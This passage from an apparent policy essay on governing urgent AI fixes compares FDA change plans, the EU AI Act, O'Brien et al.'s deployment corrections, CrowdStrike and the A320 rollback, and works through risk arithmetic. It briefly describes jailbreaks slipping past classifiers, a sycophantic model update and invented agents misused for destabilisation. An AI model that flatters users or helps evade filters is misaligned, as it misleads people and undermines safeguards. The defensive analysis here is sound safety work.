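The maker's reporting requirements depend on the danger to patients. If other protections keep the risk acceptably low, the maker can treat the patch as routine maintenance and list it in its periodic report, if the device requires one. If they don't, the guidance asks the maker to tell customers within 30 days of learning about the vulnerability, suggest interim protections, and distribute a tested fix within 60 days.

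A maker that meets these deadlines may not have to file the separate report the FDA normally requires for a correction, provided nobody has been seriously hurt and the maker shares information about such holes with the rest of the industry. The FDA has no pending approval to refuse later, but it can still act against a device it considers unsafe.

A newly discovered jailbreak resembles a security hole, because people deliberately look for both and share what they find. But the FDA's exemption is based on the assumption that the patch doesn't change how the product functions. Closing a jailbreak usually changes what the model refuses to do, so a patient asking about an overdose might get a different answer. Changing a stolen password or fixing the login system would fit the exemption better.

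Companies that run IT services have a comparable procedure for emergency changes. ITIL, widely used guidance on managing such services, describes these as changes that can't wait for the normal process, such as a repair during a major outage. A small group of senior people can authorise the change at short notice. Staff can document it afterwards and test it less than usual if there isn't time for more.

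Organisations commonly review an emergency change once service is stable, and undo it if it has made matters worse. Sometimes the emergency change is itself a reversal of an earlier one, as when airlines returned Airbus A320s to earlier software in 2025. Someone still approves the change before release, but the approvers may have little evidence and may manage the team that made it. The company may not tell anyone outside. This procedure is a much weaker safeguard than the FDA's, but an AI developer could adopt it without waiting for a regulator.

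### Deployment corrections

The closest proposal for AI comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who call their measures "deployment corrections". The measures range from blocking single users to withdrawing a model, and are part of a longer process borrowed from cybersecurity. The developer prepares for problems, watches for them, acts, and then repairs the system and studies what went wrong. If it finds a potentially catastrophic risk, it should immediately tell the relevant government bodies and other companies that could be affected.

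The developer makes most of the hard decisions in advance, including what evidence will trigger a restriction, who can order it, and what customers will use instead. In one of the paper's examples, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting and moves everyone except safety-critical customers to the previous generation of the model until it has dealt with the problem. Where a human would be too slow, software could impose the restriction automatically.

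O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that developers consider giving more people the power to stop a deployment. They cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to halt the production line. OpenAI's expert testers had no such power in April 2025.

Two invented scenarios in the paper show when an outside check might take place. In the first, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send each hour. It then learns that agents built on its model are trying to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets about computer chips. It restores the old limit for most customers and informs the authorities. Tracking down the culprits and adding safeguards takes several months, and then the company raises the limit again.

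In the second scenario, the company can't patch jailbreaks fast enough, and its model starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company withdraws the model from everyone, even its approved customers, because attackers might break into those accounts. It then trains better defences, tests them, and may ask outsiders to certify the results before restoring service.

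Both companies act before anyone reviews their decision, but their first step is to restrict the system. In the second scenario, the new defences reach users only after testing. The proposal therefore supports acting without permission more clearly than releasing new behaviour without review. It also works only for models the developer hosts, because nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

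*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), by the same group, treats deployment corrections as one layer in a larger set of defences, meant to handle dangers that testing before release has missed. It stresses that the corrections depend on thresholds for when to use them and on continuous logging and monitoring. Its account of the corrections mostly summarises the 2023 paper, and it doesn't add a rule about who should review a hurried fix or how soon.

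### Working out whether to wait

Releasing first is sometimes the wrong choice, and the sum in the first section gives a rough way to tell. It helps to split its quantities into parts that people can estimate separately. Waiting for a review costs

*a* × *e* × *T*,

where *a* is the harm the known fault does each day, *e* is the share of it that the fix would remove, and *T* is the number of days the review takes. Skipping the review costs

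*p* × *c* × *b* × *D*,

where *p* is the chance that the fix contains a serious new fault, *c* is the chance that reviewers would catch it, *b* is the harm it would do each day, and *D* is the number of days before anyone noticed it in use.

In a hypothetical case, a known fault harms 100 people a day, the fix would prevent 90% of that harm, and a review takes five days. Waiting for the review therefore harms 100 × 0.9 × 5 = 450 people. The fix has a 15% chance of introducing a new fault that would harm 200 people a day for four days, and reviewers would have a 60% chance of catching it. Skipping the review therefore harms 0.15 × 0.6 × 200 × 4 = 72 people on average, so the developer should release the fix first.

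If the new fault would harm 5,000 people a day instead of 200, skipping the review would harm 1,800 people on average, and the developer should wait. In this example, waiting is better whenever the new fault would harm more than 1,250 people a day. The choice also depends on how fast the reviewers are. Each day of waiting harms 90 people on average, so even if the new fault would harm only 200 people a day, a review that took less than about 19 hours would be worth doing first.

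An interim restriction changes how much harm waiting causes. The fix would leave 10 of the 100 daily harms in place, so waiting adds only the daily harms above 10 that occur under the restriction. Suppose the restriction also cuts the fault's harm to 10 people a day, but harms another 5 who lose a service they need. Waiting then adds 5 harms a day, or 25 over the whole review. If losing the service harms 60 people a day instead, waiting adds 300 over the review.

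| Invented case | Cost of waiting | Cost of skipping review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fault would harm 200 a day | 450 | 72 | Release first |
| New fault would harm 5,000 a day | 450 | 1,800 | Review first |
| 200 a day, with a restriction that harms 5 | 25 | 72 | Review first |
| 200 a day, with a restriction that harms 60 | 300 | 72 | Release first |

The calculation changes slightly if reviewers start work at the moment of release. Any fault they catch then lasts no longer than their review, provided the developer acts on their findings. If nobody else would notice the fault sooner, *D* equals *T*, and the length of the review cancels out. The developer should then release first if *a* × *e* is larger than *p* × *c* × *b*. This favours releasing first in the first case (90 against 18) but not in the second (90 against 450). Releasing first also requires that the developer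 can withdraw the fix quickly and that any harm it causes stops when it is withdrawn.

An early version of this reasoning comes from computer security. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, asked when a system administrator should install a patch that a software company has released. Installing it too early risks a broken patch, and installing it too late risks a break-in. They advise installing it as soon as

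A patch is worth installing when the expected cost of recovering from a faulty patch, plus the cost of installation, is no more than the expected cost of recovering from a break-in.

A patch becomes less likely to be faulty as other people install it without trouble, while a break-in becomes more likely as attackers learn about the hole it fixes. If installing costs almost nothing, and a break-in costs five times as much to clean up as a bad patch, an administrator who estimates a 10% chance that the patch is faulty should install it once the chance of a break-in reaches 2%. A study of 112 patches found that software companies had revised or withdrawn 20 of them and, based on the timing of those corrections, suggested installing patches 10 or 30 days after release.

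Beattie and colleagues' administrator can learn from other people's mistakes. A developer with one model on its own servers can do this only through a staged release. Beattie and colleagues admit that their advice would work much less well if everybody followed it. They also leave out the option of switching the service off, because they say anyone who can do without it probably shouldn't be running it. That argument is weaker for a chatbot, because the developer can disable one feature for a week and keep the rest. In the invented cases above, this option is enough to reverse the answer.

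The sums are only as accurate as their inputs, and a developer estimating seven quantities on a Sunday night will be guessing at most of them. After the accident in Hamilton, the makers of the Therac-25 believed their switch repair had removed nearly all the danger. They had not found the timing fault, so the repair's value of *e* for the next accidents was zero, and a longer investigation would have done far less harm than they thought. Counting people also treats a wrongly refused recipe and a death as equal harms unless someone weights them differently.

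### Making sure the review happens

Once a fix is out, the complaints stop and the review loses its urgency. Regulators can be slow as well. Wyeth applied to change Phenergan's label in 1981 and submitted a revised version in 1988. The FDA left the revision unanswered for years and approved the original application in 1998. A drug's formula can stay the same for that long, but after even a few months, reviewers of an AI system might be examining a version that nobody uses.

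A deadline for the later review would help if missing it had a consequence. For example, the fix could expire after two weeks unless an independent reviewer had confirmed it. If the fix expired, the system should move to a restricted version, because removing the fix alone would bring back the original fault.

Developers might also start calling ordinary changes urgent to release them sooner. The FDA's approach is a reasonable defence against this, because a company can't use "changes being effected" just by declaring an emergency. The agency wrote its list of permitted changes long before any company needed it, drawing on decades of experience with the effects of stronger warnings and extra tests. AI developers have no agreed list, and the middle of an emergency would be a bad time to write one.

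## The case for approving kinds of change in advance

The third position is to write such a list before anything goes wrong. A developer describes the changes it may need to make, the limits each must stay within and the tests each must pass, and someone independent reviews the whole plan. When a fault appears, the developer can immediately release any fix that stays within the limits and passes the tests, but any other fix has to wait for review.

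People who favour approving kinds of change in advance agree that a team in a hurry judges its own work badly, and that waiting for a reviewer can hurt people. They want reviewers to assess each kind of change before an urgent fix is needed, when they can spend weeks working out what it might break. They also want to set the pass mark before anyone knows which result would be convenient.

Existing rules contain weaker versions of this idea. OSHA lets a chemical plant replace a worn part with an equivalent one without following the change procedure it otherwise requires, and the FDA lets makers of brand-name drugs strengthen a warning before the agency approves the new wording. Regulators wrote those exemptions for many companies, whereas under the third position the developer proposes exemptions for one product, with tests designed for it.

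### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The case is most developed for medical devices, where the FDA can take a long time to approve a significant change. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) report a median review time of 151 days for devices authorised in 2024 through the 510(k) route, the usual one for moderate-risk devices. That figure covers new products as well as changes to existing ones, but five months is far too long for an urgent fix.

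In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes to a device together with the device itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain. The current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts.

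The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the maker plans. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to make them, whether a person or the software will apply them, and whether every device will get the same change. Suitable changes include retraining a model on more data to make it more accurate and accepting images from another brand of scanner.

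The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the result. The maker keeps the test data separate from the training data and sets the pass marks in advance. It compares the changed device with both the original and the latest version, which should stop small losses from adding up over several updates. If a change fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. The maker can repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

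The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests address those risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Anthropic's instruction to shorten Claude Code's replies caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, so a chatbot developer would need this part as much as a device maker does.

A maker can't use a plan to change what a device is for. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software analyses photographs of skin lesions to help a primary care doctor make a diagnosis. Under its plan, the maker can add phones and tablets without asking the FDA if their cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker has to ask before adding a heat-sensing camera, which isn't in the plan, or releasing a version for patients to use themselves, which would bring risks nobody considered when writing the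 plan.

The FDA also expects makers to follow the testing method exactly. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings makes a change that its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised to use, so it needs a new approval. Releasing a change that departs from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell. Changing the plan usually requires FDA review too, so a maker can't loosen a limit as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

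The FDA's example closest to an AI guardrail is an alarm for intensive care patients. The maker plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, provided that the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a set margin of the original. A chatbot's classifier can make the same two kinds of error, blocking harmless requests and missing harmful ones. A plan for changing the classifier would also need a target for one error and a limit on the other.

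### Few plans so far, and one published example

Few device makers have adopted these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Almarie and colleagues, who counted a different set of devices, found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 (16.7%).

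The reasons aren't clear. Dabek's team concluded that there must be unidentified barriers, while Almarie's team suggested that makers are unsure how to put the plans into practice. Neither study measured whether devices with plans are safer or get repaired faster.

There is even less of a track record for chatbots. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service reported that apparently none of them used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Most perform much narrower tasks, which makes it easier to say in advance what a good update looks like.

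One published example is Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under Fibresolve's plan. The original version used only the scan. The new one also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air they can forcibly breathe out). When that information is missing, the original version is used instead.

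The update had to detect more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly rule it out in more than 80% of those with other lung diseases. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original on either measure. In a test on 300 patients, the update detected 44.6% of cases, compared with 41.0% for the original, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, compared with 86.6%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

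This is the maker's own study of a planned improvement, so it isn't evidence about emergencies. It does show that the choice of limits matters, because these would have allowed an update slightly worse than the original. The team tested both versions on the same 300 patients, which makes the comparison fair. But a maker that tests repeated updates on the same patients will tend to keep changes that happen to suit those patients, and the results will overstate how well the system performs.

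### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, providers must pass a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. They need a new assessment if they later make a substantial modification, roughly an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or purpose.

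Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a change in a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that the change must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider had not foreseen or planned, so an engineer could probably also move a threshold by hand under a documented plan without triggering reassessment.

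The Act is much vaguer than the FDA about what a plan must contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the limits have to be. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly, because they may not have to reassess the changes they include. A plan to "adjust safety filters as necessary" would cover almost any urgent edit to a filter, but a reviewer who approved it would not have checked anything useful.

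Article 43(4) also gives little help to the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. CERRE observes that such systems generally have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved starting point for measuring a planned change. A developer could create that starting point voluntarily by having an outsider approve a description of the system, its test results and its permitted changes.

### A safety case that changes with the system

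A safety case, the kind of argument that UL 4600 requires for driverless cars, could provide that starting point. A dynamic safety case is one that the developer keeps up to date while the system is in use. The developer links each claim to the parts of the system it depends on and to a measurement that would show if the claim stopped being true.

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot almost never encourages self-harm. It supports the claim with 3,000 test conversations and a weekly check of real ones, and an independent reviewer agrees that up to three bad answers in the test are acceptable. Before releasing a new line in the system prompt, the developer identifies every claim that depends on the prompt and reruns the tests that support it. If all the claims still hold, it releases the line and records the new results. If the self-harm test now produces nine bad answers, the developer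 must either withhold the change or go to the reviewer.

A change plan lists the changes a developer may make, whereas a dynamic safety case lists what must stay true after any change. The safety case can therefore deal with a fix that nobody listed. To use one, the developer needs a good test for every important claim and must be able to run all the relevant tests in a few hours. A reviewer must also check the argument itself from time to time, because rerunning tests can't reveal a missing claim.

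### A plan for tightening a filter

A simple change plan for a chatbot might let the developer make its filter stricter by lowering a classifier's cut-off. Before release, the developer would have to run the new setting on a fixed test set of 2,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests. The developer could release the change if the filter blocked at least 95% of the harmful requests and at most 2% of the harmless ones (these figures are invented).

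One evening a new jailbreak spreads. It disguises harmful requests so that the classifier scores them at about 0.65, and the current cut-off of 0.80 lets them through. The engineers try two lower cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Within the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (current) | 95.5% | 1.0% | Yes |
| 0.60 | 97.0% | 1.8% | Yes |
| 0.45 | 98.5% | 3.1% | No |

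A cut-off of 0.60 is low enough to catch the disguised requests and stays within both limits, so the developer can release it that night. If the jailbreak had lowered the scores to 0.50, only the third setting would have worked, and the developer would have had to ask a reviewer or restrict the system.

For this kind of change, the 2% limit matters much more than the 95% limit. Lowering a cut-off never unblocks a request, so a filter that blocked 95% of harmful requests before will still block at least 95% afterwards. The 95% limit would matter if the plan also covered retraining the classifier, which could make it worse at recognising some kinds of harm.

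The result also depends on the size of the test set. The filter blocked 180 of the 10,000 harmless requests, so the true rate is probably between about 1.6% and 2.1%. If it had blocked 18 of only 1,000, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.8%. A careful plan would require the top of that range to be below the limit, and the filter would narrowly fail that rule even with the larger test set.

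An average can also hide a serious problem in one subject. Suppose 200 of the harmless requests are about medicines, and these account for 60 of the 180 that the filter blocks. The filter then blocks 1.8% of harmless requests overall but 30% of those about medicines, including some from people worried about an overdose. The plan needs separate limits for subjects where a refusal could lead to injury.

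Of the four fixes in the first section, only fix (a), the stricter threshold, fits this plan. Fix (b), a new line in the system prompt, changes what the model writes, and the test measures only what the filter blocks. A developer could make a second plan for prompts by writing some lines in advance, such as an instruction to refer questions about doses to a pharmacist, and testing each line with every new version of the prompt. That plan would cover switching on a tested line but not writing a new one.

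Fix (c), a safety fine-tune, is the hardest to plan for. The FDA's plans often allow retraining, but a device like Fibresolve gives one kind of answer, which its maker can check against the correct diagnosis. A chatbot's weights affect its answers on every subject, so a fine-tune could pass many tests and still do damage somewhere nobody tested.

Fix (d), replacing the model, would also need its own plan. The developer could name one substitute in advance and keep testing it with the current prompt, filters and tools. In an emergency, the developer could then move users to that model within minutes. A newly released model, however good its reputation, could not be used until it had been tested in the same way.

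### Emergencies that nobody planned for

Emergencies are often cases that nobody planned for, because a developer that had foreseen the fault would probably have fixed it before release. If OpenAI had written a change plan in early 2025, the plan would probably have set no limit on flattery, which OpenAI's tests weren't measuring, and the sycophantic update might have passed every test in the plan.

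The same problem affects the filter plan. Its test set is fixed, so it contains no examples of a new jailbreak. Passing the test shows that the stricter filter's side effects stay within the agreed limits, but not that the filter stops the new attack. The developer has to check that separately with fresh examples, which a reviewer can't approve in advance.

A plan can still be useful without predicting the fault, because it can describe responses that work against many faults, such as tightening a filter, switching off web browsing or returning to a tested version. For example, a developer can cut off a model's web access before knowing why it has started sending users to fraudulent websites. O'Brien and colleagues' deployment corrections rely on the same kind of preparation.

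However, most responses that work against unknown faults are restrictions. A plan is much less likely to contain the right repair for a fault that nobody imagined, so the developer may still have to choose between waiting for a review and releasing an unreviewed fix. Advance approval would still cover familiar faults, leaving reviewers more time for unfamiliar ones. After each emergency, the developer could propose adding the repair it used to the plan, so that the plan would cover similar faults in the future.

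### When other systems rely on the one that changes

A change can pass every test in its plan and still cause harm elsewhere. CERRE illustrates this with an invented hospital that has bought four AI systems from different companies. Each has passed its own assessment and works acceptably alone:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
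- System C warns ward staff when a patient is getting worse after surgery. It gives the alarm sooner for high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones, to reduce false alarms.
- System D helps staff allocate beds and decide when to send patients home, partly using System C's output.

The maker of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update is covered by a plan declared in advance, so it probably needs no new assessment. But nobody has tested Systems B and C with the new scores, and System C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

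For example, suppose System C treats anyone with a score of 10% or more as high-risk, and System A used to overestimate the risk for older patients. Before the update, an 80-year-old woman scored 12% and got the more sensitive alarm. After the update, she scores 8%, which is closer to the truth, and gets the less sensitive one. The makers of System C chose the 10% threshold by studying patients with the old scores, so their alarm may now warn nurses too late about patients like her. System D could then treat her bed as available sooner than it should.

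The FDA partly addresses this in its guidance by suggesting that makers consider whether to test an update together with other devices that its output affects. But the maker of System A may not know which alarms use its scores, and the hospital, which does know, has no say in the plan. Approving each plan separately leaves nobody responsible for checking the combination.

An urgent fix to a chatbot can cause the same trouble, because many companies build products on chatbots. A pharmacy's software might send a customer's question to a model and expect a product name in reply. If a stricter filter returns a refusal, the software may show the customer nothing or the wrong product. The chatbot's developer can warn these companies before an ordinary update, but in an emergency they may have no time to adapt.

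A limit on how much the output may change would help in both cases. The maker of System A could promise that no update will move more than 1% of patients to a different risk group unless the hospital agrees. Where its privacy rules allow, a chatbot developer could run a sample of the previous day's requests through the old and new filters and count how many results differ. It should count them separately for each business customer, because a filter that changes fewer than 1% of results overall might still block a third of the questions a pharmacy sends.

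## How software and trained models differ from bridges and buildings

Much of the case for independent review rests on examples from a hotel, a footbridge and a chemical works. Programmers can object that building practice may not carry over to AI. Engineers check a structural repair beforehand because they get only one attempt, whereas an AI developer can try a change on a copy, give it to a few users and withdraw it within the hour. Some of these differences do make review before release less necessary, but others make it more necessary.

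### Testing a copy

Structural engineers mostly have to rely on calculation. They could not have built a second Hyatt Regency and loaded its walkways until they fell, for example. A developer can copy an AI system for almost nothing, run the fixed version on thousands of stored conversations overnight, and compare its answers with the old version's. Cheap copying therefore makes independent review less necessary, but it also makes review easier, because an outside reviewer with access to a copy can run the same tests.

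A software test shows much less about untested cases than a structural test does. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, so one heavy load tests all the lighter ones. This reasoning does not work for software. The Therac-25 could run a safety check correctly 255 times and skip it on the next pass. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request in one wording and answer it in another. Passing 5,000 tests is weak evidence of how it will handle a kind of request that none of them included.

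A small edit can also have a large effect far from where it is made. This can happen in structures too, as when splitting the Hyatt's rods in two doubled the load on a connection. But an engineer could trace that load on a drawing, whereas a sentence added to a system prompt can affect any answer the model gives.

### A model has no drawing

The source code of ordinary software is something like an engineer's drawings. A patient reader can follow it, though the makers of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine still missed serious faults in theirs. A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and no plan shows which of them produce, for example, its advice about overdoses. Nobody can reliably calculate from the weights how a retrained model will answer, so its developers have to run it to find out.

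Felipe, a technical lead on Google's Gemini safety team, told The Prodcast, Google's podcast about running large software services, that his team can't predict every way a model will fail. Fixing one problem can also set off another. He described a wide range of fixes:

- Blocking the exact wording of a jailbreak takes minutes, but users can get round the block by rephrasing.
- Training only a narrow part of the model takes a couple of hours, and deploying the result takes a couple more.
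- A small extra round of ordinary training takes weeks, mostly because staff have to design it and prepare the data.

The quickest of these fixes, a filter that blocks one sentence, is also the easiest to predict because it affects only requests containing that sentence. Targeted training is more useful because it also works on rewordings that nobody listed, but nobody can be sure what else it will affect. It also removes the wait that slower training imposes. A day of review adds little to the delay when a fix takes three weeks to train, but it may be the longest step when training takes an afternoon.

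A structural engineer can find a fatal error in a bridge's drawings by redoing a calculation. A trained model has no equivalent drawing, and a reviewer can't find a fine-tune's side effects by reading its description or even all of its training examples. Approval of the plan therefore gives less assurance for a model than for a bridge, and tests that the reviewer chooses and runs matter more.

The parts around the model are easier to check by reading. If a developer disconnects a model's only web tool, the model can't browse. Parker, a product manager who works with Felipe, said on the same podcast that people often don't realise how many instructions and documents a live system gives its model. Several people may write different parts, and the model may end up with two opposite instructions. A reviewer who reads the whole text could spot that contradiction in minutes.

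### One fault in every copy

A bad weld endangers one building, but a bad software update can reach every customer before the company can respond to the first complaint. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on other organisations' computers, released a faulty update on 19 July 2024 that showed how quickly this can happen.

At 04:09 UTC that Friday, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows machines an update meant to collect data on possible new methods of attack. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes this as part of regular operations, so it was a routine change, not an urgent fix. The new file triggered a memory error that crashed Windows. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the company withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes, by which time it had crashed more than eight million machines. The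 Stack puts the number at over 8.5 million. Either figure means an average of more than 100,000 machines a minute.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair the others. Those machines already had the bad file on their disks, and many crashed, restarted and crashed again. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a workaround for machines that couldn't stay online long enough to download the good version. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were connected again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

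The Stack reports that CrowdStrike had relied on an automated validator to approve updates of this kind, without testing how they behaved on machines like its customers'. Loading the file onto a few ordinary PCs would probably have exposed the fault. Afterwards, the company promised to improve its testing and give customers more control over how they received updates.

A developer that hosts its own chatbot can undo a bad change more easily than CrowdStrike could, because the model runs on the developer's servers. Once the developer withdraws the change, new requests go to the old version and users have nothing to repair. But the fault can spread just as fast, and every business that built a product on the chatbot may get it at the same moment. Running a second copy of the model doesn't help a customer much, because both copies have the same fault.

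### Returning the A320 to earlier software

Airliners are a closer comparison than buildings, because thousands share a design and much of that design is software. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down without a command. It lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

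Investigators turned to the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the moving surfaces on the tail and wings. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) explains that the computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the tail surfaces could move in a way that overstressed the aircraft. Earlier versions on the same type of computer didn't have the problem, and EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, attributes it to a software update.

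Software can make a system vulnerable to radiation because software is often part of the defence. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes how a single particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1. Designers guard against this by having several channels do the same calculation and vote on the answer, or by storing three copies of critical data. Daniels, an engineer who has worked on Airbus software, suspects that L104 added a function without enough of this protection. He calls this a guess, and the NTSB was still investigating when he wrote in May 2026.

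On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made this rollback compulsory the same day. Until it was done, an interim restriction limited the aircraft to at most three flights, without passengers, to reach a workshop. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) repeats these terms.

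Airbus expected the work to take three hours per aircraft. Mechanics could load the old software into some computers without removing them, but had to replace the others with units that already carried it. Industry sources quoted in CTV News' *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* expected about two-thirds of the affected jets to need only a brief grounding. According to Airbus (2025), fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change by 1 December.

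A new version written that week would have needed much more checking, because any line of it might have introduced a fault. Airlines had already flown L103+, so the evidence for it still existed and the reviewers had fewer questions to answer. They needed to know whether the old version had the same fault, whether it still suited the rest of the aircraft, and what the aircraft would lose without the newer version.

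Airbus had already answered the first question by finding that earlier versions weren't vulnerable. The second took longer to settle completely. Airbus revised its alert twice by the following day, partly to clarify which aircraft configurations it covered, and EASA's replacement directive in July 2026 clarified the changes airlines had to make to their flight manuals. The danger depended on the aircraft as well as the software, so Airbus' list left out older A320s that had neither upturned "sharklet" wingtips nor a function that reduces the load on the wings, even if they ran L104.

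The rollback probably also made the aircraft less safe in some ways. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) presents L104 as an upgrade to make loss of control in flight less likely. L104 limited how far the nose could rise in a backup control mode, and kept some protections working after certain double failures. Airlines that went back to L103+ presumably lost these improvements. Removing a known fault was worth losing protection against a rare combination of events, but somebody had to compare the two risks. An AI developer that restores last month's model may likewise bring back a jailbreak that this month's model had blocked.

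The order took effect before the public could comment. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) explains that the danger justified skipping the usual comment period, and invites comments afterwards. EASA consulted on its replacement directive later, in April 2026. The order came on the same day as Airbus' alert, but 29 days after the JetBlue flight. During those 29 days, investigators had the computers examined at the factory of their maker, Thales, while airlines kept flying other aircraft with L104.

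### What a staged release can find

A developer can release a chatbot fix to 1% of users and check for failures before releasing it to everyone, which a structural engineer can't do with a bridge. The developer can also use simple arithmetic to work out how much such a trial will reveal.

Suppose each conversation has a chance *p* of triggering a serious fault. The chance that *n* conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest fault rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this equal to 5%:

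(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

For a large *n*, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1 in 1,000. After a million, the upper limit falls to about 3 in a million.

In a staged release, a first stage of a few hundred machines would have been enough to find CrowdStrike's fault, because machines crashed soon after loading the file. Rarer faults take far more use to find. A fault that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations produces about 10 cases in a million. The table shows what a one-day first stage would find in a service that handles 10 million conversations a day (an invented figure).

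| Share of conversations using the fix | Conversations in the first day | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

These cases are useful only if somebody notices them. A computer crash is easy to notice, but a user who gets bad medical advice may never find out that it was bad. Parker described thumbs-down ratings, comments and social media posts as a very partial glimpse of what users experience. If one affected user in 50 complains, ten cases produce an average of 0.2 complaints, and there is an 82% chance that the developer receives none. A million conversations without a complaint would then rule out only fault rates above about 150 in a million, a bound 50 times weaker than if the developer noticed every failure.

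The formula also assumes that later conversations will be like the early ones. People looking for jailbreaks may not be among the first 1% of users. Airbus was offering L104 to airlines in 2024, and the JetBlue incident came in late 2025. Any number of flights without strong radiation would have been poor evidence of how the computer would behave when exposed to it.

Finally, a staged release delays the fix for everyone outside the first stage, just as a review would. If the fix goes to 1% of users for a day, the other 99% keep the old fault for that day. But the review can happen during the first stage, with reviewers reading those users' conversations as they arrive. That would also help catch problems nobody complains about.

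### How much old evidence survives a change

A developer making an urgent fix may already have a year of good experience with the system, and will want to count that experience towards the fixed version. A competent structural engineer can often show that a repair leaves most of a building's loads unchanged. For software, it is harder to judge whether earlier experience still applies. A 2020 paper by Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao examines how to judge the reliability of a new system that people believe is better than the one it replaces. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) both cite that paper.

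Even a small doubt about whether the old evidence still applies can outweigh that evidence. Three million conversations without a failure put the old system's failure rate below about 1 in a million. Suppose reviewers are 90% sure that a new line in the prompt can't affect this kind of failure, but think that if it does, the rate could be 1 in 1,000. They should then expect an average rate of about 0.1 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times the old limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. An hour spent testing the new line might improve this estimate, but another three million conversations with the old version wouldn't.

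Old evidence can be unsafe to reuse even if the new version is certainly no worse. In a made-up example, a developer thinks before a fix that there is a 10% chance its system has a fault that appears in 1 of 100,000 conversations, and a 90% chance that it doesn't. The fix can't make anything worse, but if the fault exists, the fix might only make it ten times rarer instead of removing it. The developer then runs the fixed system for a million conversations and sees no failures.

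| | Developer assumes the old fault rate, 1 in 100,000 | Fix has made the fault rarer, 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failures if the fault is there | 0.005% | 37% |
| Chance that the fault is there, given no failures | 0.0005% | 4% |
| Estimated failure rate | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 25 million |

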